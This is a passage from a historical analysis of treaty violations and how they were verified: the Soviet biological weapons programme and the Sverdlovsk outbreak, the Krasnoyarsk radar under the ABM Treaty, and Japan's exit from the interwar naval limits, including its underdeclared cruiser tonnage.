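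There is no evidence that the expansion depended on the deception, although the operation ended only months before the Central Committee's decision. None of the available Politburo papers or accounts of Ovchinnikov's memorandum mentions the false reports, and no former Soviet insider has recalled them. Zilinskas also thinks that the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, even if they did not tell others. The deception may still have strengthened a case that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were already making.

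The expected military value is harder to judge. Smithson, relying largely on Alibek, describes a doctrine under which the Soviet Union would have used biological weapons alongside nuclear ones in a total war. The scientists whom Zilinskas interviewed suggested uses against the survivors of a nuclear exchange or against China, but he calls these educated conjectures. He also notes that the word "biological" never appears in two volumes of interviews with senior Soviet military planners, conducted between 1990 and 1993. Extreme secrecy could explain this omission, but so could the weapons having little place in the main war plans.

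Secrecy also had a military drawback, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. After the Soviet Union signed the convention, the programme was useful only for surprise in a war.

Finally, the risk of exposure was low, since no inspector would test Biopreparat's civilian cover. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means the chance of detection in any one period was close to zero. The low risk explains why the leadership could approve the programme without much worry, but not why anyone wanted it.

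The available evidence suggests that a scientist and a general, who each stood to gain from the programme, did the most to bring it about. Fear of American cheating probably helped them persuade sceptics. If so, greater American openness might have weakened their argument, but they would still have had a personal interest in pushing for the programme.

### Suspicion before 1979

Western intelligence agencies knew very little about the programme in its early decades. In a 1954 estimate, US analysts said they knew of no specific Soviet work on biological weapons. In another in 1963, they concluded that the Soviet Union had an active research effort, but they had found no mass production plant and had too little evidence for a firm assessment of offensive work.

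In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons. Smithson calls the agency's assessment far off the mark, but on this point it may have been fairly accurate when the CIA wrote it, since Zilinskas describes the same scepticism within the Defence Ministry in the late 1960s. The assessment was out of date within about two years, and the CIA had no source who could report the change.

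During the 1970s, American and British analysts identified several possible weapons sites, including a military compound in Sverdlovsk, but they could not confirm what happened inside them.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from that installation, Compound 19, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. NTI puts the death toll at 66 to 68. Soviet officials told local doctors, and later the world, that the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

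The first report in the West appeared in October 1979, in a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes a CIA report from that month which treats a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. After émigrés gave more detailed accounts in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

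US intelligence soon concluded that the compound had released the anthrax. The CIA called its evidence circumstantial but compelling. It then asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the material. He was not convinced. Much of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had helped discredit a separate American charge, that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation of the outbreak.

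Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him visit. In 1992 and 1993 his team examined autopsy slides, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team also mapped where each victim had been, and found that nearly all had been in a narrow zone downwind of the compound. He published this result in 1994, 15 years after the accident. Even then he thought the release might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the convention permits. American weapons specialists thought his estimate of its size was far too low.

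The intelligence agencies had been right about the cause, but their critics had good reason to ask for better evidence, because a false accusation could also have damaged the convention.

### Pasechnik, private pressure and Yeltsin's admission

The US government first formally reported Soviet non-compliance with the convention in January 1984. It did not learn how large the violation was until late October 1989, when Pasechnik defected to Britain and gave an insider's account of Biopreparat. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Hoffman's October date better fits the order of events in the Soviet papers.

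Those papers show Soviet officials arguing over how much to admit. In January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States and telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee officials complained that he had no right to disclose anything about biological weapons, even to the 15 people who had received the draft.

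The American and British governments acted quietly. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter with Gorbachev at their Malta summit in December 1989, when Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position were more pressing. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow protested jointly. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev what Hoffman calls a very selective account of the programme, so Soviet officials were misleading their own president as well as foreign governments.

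Bush raised the issue privately with Gorbachev in June. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Further negotiation led to the first American and British visits to suspected sites in January 1991. Their Soviet hosts denied everything, and the visitors left more suspicious.

Russia admitted the violations only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, spoke publicly of "a lag in implementing" the convention. The following month he told Bush that the American accusations were correct and that an accident at a weapons facility had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In April he banned by decree any work that breached the convention. He had a strong reason to cooperate, because the US Senate had made aid for dismantling Russian strategic weapons conditional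 on progress towards compliance.

Alibek defected to the United States later in 1992. As Biopreparat's deputy director, he knew more about its work than Pasechnik did, and he told the Americans that parts of the programme were still running.

### Measuring the detection lag

The detection lag depends on which event counts as a confident finding.

| Event | From signature (April 1972) | From entry into force (March 1975) |
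|---|---|---|
| First formal US report of non-compliance (January 1984) | 11 years 9 months | 8 years 10 months |
| Pasechnik's defection (October 1989) | 17 years 6 months | 14 years 7 months |
| Yeltsin's first public admission (January 1992) | 19 years 9 months | 16 years 10 months |

The most reasonable figure is 14 years and 7 months, from the convention's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. A party could not violate the convention before it took effect, and Pasechnik was the first source who could describe the programme's purpose and size from direct knowledge. The 1984 report was correct that the Soviet Union was cheating, but qualified outsiders still disputed its evidence, and American officials were underestimating the programme. Counting to Yeltsin's admission would measure the time until a confession rather than the time until another party established the violation.

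If Zilinskas's date for the defection is right, the lag was seven months shorter. Either way, the Soviet Union had well over a decade to develop weapons before another government could describe the violation with confidence.

### Why satellites and intercepts did not settle the matter

Biological weapons plants have few distinctive features that a satellite can photograph. Smithson points out that their equipment is also much the same as that in factories that make medicines, dairy products or alcohol, so even a visitor may struggle to tell a military plant from a civilian one.

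Satellites and intercepts recorded useful evidence at Sverdlovsk, but analysts recognised its importance only after émigrés told them where and when to look. They could infer from roadblocks and decontamination trucks that something dangerous had happened near a military site, but not whether the laboratory had been making a weapon, which the convention banned, or testing a vaccine, which it allowed.

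Insiders could explain what the work was for, but monitors cannot control when an insider will come forward. Biopreparat's scientists lived under close KGB surveillance, often in closed cities, and only the most trusted could travel abroad. Many disliked the work, according to Smithson, but the programme ran under the convention for more than 14 years before one of its senior figures escaped. Proposals to protect AI whistleblowers face a similar difficulty in closed political systems.

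Inspectors with strong enough powers might have done better, as United Nations teams later did in Iraq.

### Why the trilateral process stalled

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement that began the trilateral process. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. The three governments agreed to arrange visits to one another's non-military sites, with unrestricted access, and planned to extend the visits to military sites later.

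American and British teams visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. They found that much of the infrastructure remained and had no commercial purpose. Two new defectors had meanwhile reported that illegal work was continuing. President Bill Clinton and his defence secretary raised the matter with Moscow several times, and in May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open its military laboratories that August. The visits had not taken place by May 1996, and the process ended that year.

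Much of the failure came from the people in charge. Yeltsin appointed Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, to lead the committee meant to carry out his decree. NTI reports that many officials who had run the Soviet programme gained control of both Russia's biological defence work and the commission overseeing disarmament. They had careers and budgets to protect, and Yeltsin could not or would not overrule them.

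The promise of equal treatment had helped persuade Moscow to accept visits, but it also gave Russian officials a way to delay them. Russian teams visited American sites and then accused the United States of continuing its own offensive work. Russian negotiators also demanded agreed rules and definitions before anyone could enter a military laboratory, and asked for access to American military medical laboratories abroad.

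The closed laboratories do not by themselves prove that the violation continued, because even a compliant government has security reasons to refuse entry. The trilateral process never resolved this trade-off between transparency and security.

### The failed verification protocol

Other parties tried to repair the convention itself by negotiating a protocol, from 1995, that would have added verification measures. Many governments knew the United States disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject both the text and the negotiations, as it did in 2001 (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined violator and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

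The Soviet case gives some support to the first argument. In October 1987 Moscow declared five Defence Ministry laboratories under a voluntary data exchange but kept Biopreparat's weapons work hidden, and the visitors of 1991 heard only denials. But their visits deepened suspicion, and a legal right to return would have made the deception harder to maintain.

### Present accusations and denials

The U.S. State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, assesses that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. It states that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. This is a firmer position than in the mid-1990s, when the American government reported only "concerns". In the 2025 report, the department also finds North Korea in violation.

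The published evidence against Russia is mostly indirect. Russia is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on biological weapons. In its annual declarations to other parties, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about defensive research and has never mentioned its military sites. The State Department describes the renovated buildings as infrastructure that "could support" an offensive programme, but they could equally support a defensive one. Its stronger conclusion presumably rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The United States and Russia did not discuss the matter in 2024, although Washington imposed new sanctions that May.

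Russia denies having biological weapons or doing any illegal work on them. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, it has retracted Yeltsin's admission, and officials now say the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said the State Department's 2021 report lacked conclusive evidence and dismissed it as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

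## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

While it was hiding its biological weapons, the Soviet Union was also breaking the ABM Treaty. In about 1981 it began building a radar about 30 storeys high near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from any border, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States found the site by satellite in 1983. Soviet officials denied the violation for six years before they admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down.

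### Why the treaty limited radars

A missile defence needs radars to find incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. The largest radars take years to build, longer than the other parts of the system. A country that finished them in advance could add interceptors quickly and have a nationwide defence before its rival could respond. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in September 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told Soviet foreign minister Shevardnadze that the limit on radars was an "insurance policy" against this. Shultz said the radars took so long to build that each side could notice them before they were finished.

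Both countries also needed large radars to warn them of a missile attack, and one radar may be able to do both jobs. The treaty separated the two uses by location. Article VI(b), which Nitze and Timbie quote in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, required new early-warning radars to be on the border, facing outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles but loses sight of the warheads once they pass over it, whereas one deep inside the country can follow them towards their targets.

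The rule had a weak point because the two sides never agreed on how to tell an early-warning radar from one for tracking objects in space, which could be built anywhere. A statement attached to the treaty listed space tracking among the five purposes allowed for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, American negotiators concluded in 1988 that the lack of an agreed distinction had given the Soviets their cover story.

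### The radar and its discovery

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the radar to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved a new series of early-warning radars, including one at Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk. Its receiver was 86 metres high and stood 840 metres from its transmitter. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret National Photographic Interpretation Center report based on satellite photographs, put the site about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. The antennas faced northeast across Siberia, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away, and would have closed a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

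The analysts first identified the radar in July 1983. By then workers had installed the transmitter's antenna up to about three-quarters of its height, but cloud hid the receiver. The analysts estimated from the pace of work on similar radars that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier, in about the first half of 1981. The 1985 Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the late discovery to cloud and the long Arctic night.

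The United States raised the matter that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints. In a report to Congress on 23 January 1984, the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration dropped the qualifier in its next report, in February 1985.

### Missile defence or cheaper early warning

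Some American officials saw the radar as preparation for a nationwide missile defence. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said such radars "constitute the foundation" of any territorial defence. In a 1988 letter to Reagan, twenty senators argued that the radar was close to missile bases that a defence would protect, and that placing it inland had reduced the warning time by at least six minutes. By their reasoning, a government that wanted only early warning would have built it on the coast.

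The radar's design suggested that it was built for early warning rather than missile defence. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the radars of Moscow's permitted missile defence leaned at 25 or 30 degrees. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that the radar was vulnerable to direct attack and to interference from nuclear explosions. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that intelligence analysts disagreed about how useful it would be for missile defence. When members of Congress visited in September 1987, they found ordinary windows on most floors and no protection against nuclear blast. An attacker could have disabled the radar at the start of a war, when a missile defence would have needed it.

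Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, former Soviet officials who worked on arms control in Moscow, wrote that the government had considered a lawful site at Norilsk, in the Arctic, where construction would have been extremely difficult. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Krasnoyarsk*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Cost also explains why the Soviets accepted a site that gave fewer minutes of warning, which had made the senators suspicious.

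Savel'yev and Detinov had some reason to prefer a harmless explanation, but papers not written for foreign readers support their account. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Central Committee's staff, kept many internal documents. In a note dated 24 December 1986, he acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern direction of missile threat. He added that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space. In September 1989, Shevardnadze gave his new American counterpart, James Baker, the same explanation as Savel'yev and Detinov, that it was an early-warning radar built there for convenience and to save money.

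Russia's later behaviour also fits this account. After the US withdrawal in 2002 ended the treaty's limits, Russia built another early-warning radar near Yeniseysk. *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, presents the new radar as filling the gap Gorbachev had left.

The evidence therefore strongly suggests that the radar was built for early warning, not missile defence. It does not show an innocent mistake, since the decision-makers considered a lawful site at Norilsk and chose a cheaper one. The other causes of violations that Chayes and Chayes identify, vague wording and lack of means, explain only part of the case. The Soviet Union used the treaty's vague wording as an excuse, and although Norilsk would have been expensive, a superpower could probably have afforded it. The Soviet Union also gained little from the violation. Podvig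 judges that the gap in early-warning coverage was not a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuitable for a disarming first strike.

### The space-tracking story and the American radars

For six years the Soviet government said the radar tracked objects in space. American officials disputed this in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty. The antennas were at the best angle for watching the horizon, where missiles would first appear. They could not have followed Soviet spacecraft during launch or landing, or tracked the first orbit of satellites launched from the main Californian site. The radar also closely resembled others that Soviet officials had described as early-warning radars.

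Moscow countered that the United States was itself violating the treaty by replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array ones. Neither site was on the edge of American territory. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet negotiator, pointed out that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 had been of this type.

The United States answered that Article VI(b) restricted only radars deployed "in the future". The two sites, in Greenland and England, had been in use before the treaty, which did not forbid modernising them. This reading was defensible, but the treaty did not specify whether a far more capable replacement counted as a new deployment. The comparison with Krasnoyarsk was weaker on military grounds, because the two sites were badly placed to guide a defence of the United States.

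Shevardnadze proposed that Soviet experts visit Thule, just as members of Congress had visited Krasnoyarsk. Shultz declined, replying that "what you see is not as important as what we say." He meant that the dispute was about the law, and a visit would only confirm that the United States was modernising the radar there. The American visit to Krasnoyarsk had similar limits. It helped specialists judge what the radar could do, but satellite photographs had already shown the location and direction that made it illegal.

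### Offers to trade the radar

Soviet leaders tried for four years to get something in return for giving up the radar.

| Date | Soviet offer | What Moscow wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | An end to the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | Suspend construction, and do so at once | Nothing |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the radar | A US promise to keep to the ABM Treaty for nine or ten years |
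| September 1988 | Turn it into an international space research centre | US agreement to keep part of the facility |
| September 1989 | Dismantle it completely | Nothing |

Soviet officials had been preparing the July 1988 offer for months. On 21 November 1987, Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and three other senior officials signed *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which recommends trading the Krasnoyarsk radar for the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. The paper adds that, as a "last resort", the Soviet Union could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if it and the United States both promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

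They wanted that promise because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for a partly space-based missile defence. In 1985 his administration had adopted a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would allow tests of space-based weapons using new technology. Most of the treaty's American negotiators rejected this reading. The Soviet government could now offer to give up an illegal radar of modest military value in exchange for limits on a programme it feared. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* connects the July offer to the aim of limiting that programme. The United States refused to make concessions in return for the correction of a violation.

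Soviet officials were more candid in private. In August 1988 Karpov told William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested blocking part of its beam, and later proposed that the two countries run the radar together. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks also records his warning that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar. Moscow had spent a great deal on it and wanted to use it if possible.

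By late September the two sides were arguing over how much of the radar had to be dismantled. The Soviet negotiators were willing to remove the transmitter's antenna but wanted to keep the buildings. Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to insist on destroying both antennas and the buildings that held them, because a country could refit intact buildings much faster than it could start again. The site's offices and power supply could stay. This standard followed from the purpose of the original rule, which was to guarantee years of warning.

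### Pressure without ending the treaty

Reagan's advisers considered declaring the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough under international law to let the other side suspend some or all of a treaty. In July 1988 the main government agencies favoured the declaration three to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). But no agency proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and none had a military response it wanted to carry out. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, staff papers attached to a memo by the national security adviser, Powell, record the objection that a declaration without action might look weak. The defence secretary doubted that Congress would fund a response. Reagan never made the declaration, and two days before he left office he wrote in his diary that there was no time.

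The administration instead threatened to withhold new arms agreements, which Gorbachev wanted. When the review conference closed without agreement at the end of August 1988, the administration announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. The threat mainly affected START, which was still under negotiation, because the United States had already signed the INF Treaty the previous December, with the radar still in place.

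In September 1989 Gorbachev gave way and promised in a letter to the new president, George H. W. Bush, to take down the radar without conditions. At the same time, his government stopped insisting that START depend on limits to American missile defence. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty and compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids.

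Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Ignorance cannot explain all of that time, because Katayev had described the violation in writing almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the 1987 paper that discussed what to ask for in exchange.

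### Why a visible violation took so long to correct

The detection lag was about two and a half to three years, from the start of construction in the first half of 1981 to the "almost certainly" finding of January 1984. The lag to the first satellite sighting was six months shorter. The comparable lag for the biological weapons programme was more than 14 years.

The response lag was much longer. Gorbachev's promise came five years and eight months after the January 1984 finding. Demolition began only in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), so the lag was six years and four months, not counting the time needed to finish the work.

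Diplomacy took longer to remove the radar than the warning time the treaty had provided. In January 1984 American analysts thought the radar's exterior could be finished by 1986. If the Soviet Union had kept building, the radar might well have been working before diplomacy removed it. The United States could tolerate the delay because a usable missile defence would also have needed many interceptors and other radars, and building those would have given further warning.

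Better monitoring would have done little to speed up the radar's removal, since both governments knew where it was and which way it faced. The Consultative Commission could discuss the violation but could not order the radar removed. Moscow had reasons to wait as long as it hoped for a concession in return, and Washington had no penalty it was ready to use that would not damage the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the deal ends when one side detects cheating, but the United States kept this one because it had more to lose from ending the treaty than from an unfinished radar.

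The treaty survived partly because Soviet leaders valued its limits on American missile defence and large majorities in Congress wanted to preserve it. Gorbachev also wanted START, which the treaty's collapse would have endangered. He and Bush signed START on 31 July 1991.

The effect of American pressure is hard to separate from Gorbachev's wider change of policy. The American refusal to conclude START gave him a reason to give up the radar, but it had failed to produce an unconditional offer in 1988. By late 1989 he was making several concessions at once and was more willing to overrule the military. A Soviet leader with less interest in START could have finished the radar, and the United States would have had to accept it or put the ABM Treaty at risk.

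## Japan's exit from naval limits in the 1930s

Japan left the naval treaties lawfully. It gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later, which let it build the largest battleships in the world. While the treaties were still in force, Japan and Italy had also built cruisers heavier than they declared. The undeclared weight in Japan's best-documented class of cruisers added up to about one extra ship.

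### The bargain of 1922

The Washington Treaty limited the capital ships of the United States, the British Empire and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. It also stopped nearly all construction of capital ships for ten years from November 1921 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The three powers had to scrap every capital ship not on an agreed list, including most of those under construction.

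Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of American strength rather than 60%. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, explains that the staff expected an attacking fleet to need at least a 50% advantage over the defender. The American fleet would be about 43% stronger than Japan's at the 70% ratio, but about 67% stronger at 60%, which was more than the staff thought an attacker needed.

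Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% in exchange for the freeze on Pacific bases. The freeze covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, so an American fleet would have to fight near Japan without strong bases close by. Roger Dingman, in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, treats this exchange as the core of the agreement. Kato also doubted that Japan could afford a naval race, since the only country able to lend it the money was the United States.

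Some naval officers never accepted the Washington Treaty. Their leader, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, thought that a sovereign country had a right to an equal fleet. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how this opposition grew during the 1920s, especially in the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. The Navy Ministry, which ran the navy, continued to support the limits. As late as September 1928, a navy research committee reported that most of the navy thought the Washington system had benefited Japan.

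### Cruisers and the London Treaty of 1930

The Washington Treaty limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could build. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to set such a limit, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan again wanted 70% of American strength. Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise that gave Japan 69.75% in smaller warships overall but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers, the type both navies considered most important. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to delay its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72.2% of American strength in that class in 1935 and a smaller share afterward.

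Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, opposed the compromise. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled him with the emperor's support. A cheering crowd met the returning negotiators at Tokyo Station, but opponents then accused the government of usurping the emperor's supreme command of the armed forces, as the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes. Hamaguchi won ratification, but an assassin shot him about six weeks later, and he eventually died of his wounds.

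### How Japan left

In September 1933 the new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, told an American reporter that Japan would demand different ratios at the next conference. A year later the US naval attaché in Tokyo warned Washington that Japan would seek equality and renounce the treaty before the end of 1934, according to The World War II Multimedia Database.

In preliminary talks in London that October, Japanese delegates demanded a "common upper limit", a single ceiling on total tonnage for all three navies. Davis (1936), who led the American delegation, told the US Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that this would have changed the 5:5:3 ratio to 3:3:3 or 5:5:5. He argued that equal fleets would in practice make Japan superior because the three countries had different defence needs. Britain and the United States had to divide their ships between oceans, while Japan could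 keep its fleet near home.

The United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

The Washington Treaty required all its parties to confer within a year of any notice of termination. They met in London on 9 December 1935, and Japan repeated its demand. On 15 January 1936, after every other delegation had refused, Admiral Nagano Osami and his colleagues walked out. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in March that limited the size of individual ships but not the total size of each fleet.

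Japan kept dealing with the other parties under the old treaties until they lapsed on 31 December 1936. The Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* shows that American and Japanese diplomats were still exchanging notes on 30 December about which ships each country could keep under the 1930 treaty.

### Why Japan left

Matsudaira, by now ambassador in London, told Davis in November 1934 that Japanese hostility to the ratio came from anger at the US Immigration Act of 1924, which had barred Japanese immigrants. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen". The resentment was real, but it does not explain why Japan left when it did, because, as Oh points out, it had not stopped Japan from cooperating earlier. Western powers had rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant in 1919, yet Japan signed the Washington Treaty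 three years later. In 1930, six years after the immigration law, it signed the London treaty, accepting a compromise that Matsudaira himself had negotiated.

Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, blames the relationship between the navy and the government. He argues that the navy acted rationally as an institution, because its job was to oppose limits it thought endangered the country. Civilian leaders should have weighed the navy's advice against diplomatic concerns, but flaws in the system dating from the late nineteenth century gave the navy too much political influence. In a later book, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

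This account explains how a military service could impose its policy on a government but not, by itself, why Japan left the naval limits when it did, since the same flaws existed in 1930, when Hamaguchi overruled the naval staff.

The treaties' supporters lost power between 1930 and 1934. The Depression discredited the politicians who had linked naval limits with balanced budgets and the gold standard. Naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi on 15 May 1932, and many Japanese regarded the killers as heroes. The Naval General Staff used the crisis to take authority from the Navy Ministry, and in 1933 and 1934 Navy Minister Osumi Mineo forced out the moderate senior officers. By the time Japan gave notice of withdrawal, few people in government were both willing and able to resist the navy.

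Oh considers the Depression the decisive shock, but it did not lead directly to withdrawal. Dingman notes that the 1929 crash at first made naval limits more attractive, as an easy way to save money. Politicians later came to believe that government spending, including on warships, would revive their economies.

The Manchurian crisis began in September 1931, when the Japanese army seized the region from China without approval from Tokyo. The invasion showed that officers could defy the government without being punished. In 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, so it had less goodwill abroad to protect. The crisis and the worst of the Depression in Japan came so close together that we cannot tell from their timing which mattered more to Japan's exit from the naval limits.

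American shipbuilding also worried the Japanese navy. For years the United States had built far fewer ships than the treaties allowed, which gave Japan a better ratio in actual ships than the one the treaties set. Roosevelt ordered nearly $250 million of naval construction soon after taking office in 1933. The following year Congress authorised more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft.

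Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, believed that Japan had based its policy on the assumption that the United States would never build up to its limits (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1934). In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman said that American building "to Treaty limits causes uneasiness in Japan" (Ashburton Guardian, *Naval Policy*, 1936). But Kato Kanji's demand for equality was more than a decade old, and Osumi had already announced that Japan would seek new ratios when Congress approved its large programme. American building probably made withdrawal more urgent, but it did not create the demand for parity.

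Japan's aims had also grown. In 1934 Matsudaira proposed that the United States recognise the western Pacific as Japan's sphere, in return for Japan recognising the eastern Pacific as America's. A fleet 70% the size of the American one might have been enough to defend Japan, but parity would have made it much harder for the United States to interfere with Japanese expansion in Asia.

The collapse of civilian control seems to have been the main reason Japan left when it did. The most convincing evidence is the contrast between 1930, when the naval staff objected and lost, and 1934, when it got its way under much the same constitution, after murders and purges had removed or frightened its opponents. Japan's wider ambitions in Asia help to explain why it demanded parity rather than a somewhat better ratio.

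Grew foresaw the danger but misjudged what Japan would do next. He thought Japan would "under no circumstances" invite a naval race and would compromise once the United States had finished its ships. He based this mainly on Japan's finances. The army and navy already took about 47% of the national budget for 1935–36, and the national debt was approaching a year's national income. This gave the government good reason to compromise, but the navy was not responsible for balancing the budget.

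### Hidden tonnage in Japanese and Italian cruisers

The London Treaty allowed Japan to build another 50,955 tons of cruisers by the end of 1936, according to Navypedia, a reference site on warships. The naval staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. The first four became the Mogami class, and the staff wanted each to carry 15 guns. Japan thus arrived at the declared weight by dividing up its remaining allowance rather than by working out what a ship with 15 guns would weigh.

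| Cruiser | Declared tons | Treaty maximum | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami class (Japan) | 8,500 | 10,000 | About 11,000 |
| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,683 |

The actual figure for the Italian ship comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Both designs broke the 10,000-ton limit on a single cruiser. Japan's false declaration also left 10,000 tons out of the count toward its total allowance, because four ships were each 2,500 tons overweight. Italy had not accepted the 1930 limits on total cruiser tonnage, so only the limit on each ship applied to it.

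The excess was hard to see from outside. The treaties measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A foreign observer could estimate a ship's weight from how deep it sat in the water, but would not know how much fuel it was carrying. A Mogami-class cruiser carried 2,400 tons of oil, according to *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition guide from the US Division of Naval Intelligence. This was almost exactly the weight Japan had hidden, so an overweight ship with nearly empty tanks would have looked much like a ship of the declared weight with full ones.

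The Japanese and Italian navies could weigh their own ships, so they had the means to know the true tonnage. Naval historians generally say that the British discovered the Italian excess in 1936, when the damaged Gorizia went into dock at Gibraltar. It is less clear what American intelligence knew about the Mogami class while the treaties were in force. The American guide gives an official weight of 8,500 tons and an estimate of 14,000, but it dates from October 1942, after Japan had fitted the ships with heavier guns.

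### What the powers could monitor, and what they left unlimited

Britain and the United States knew they might miss small violations of this kind. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1932 assessment in which the British Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary for counting ships or checking gun sizes. Spies and newspapers would report a new battleship long before it was finished. The Admiralty admitted it could miss a modest excess in tonnage but expected to detect a large one. American officials also thought capital ships were easy to count and hard to hide.

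Accepting the risk of some cheating made sense because an extra thousand tons could improve a cruiser's armour or guns but would not change the balance between whole fleets. Inspectors who measured every ship would have caught more cheating, but the United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

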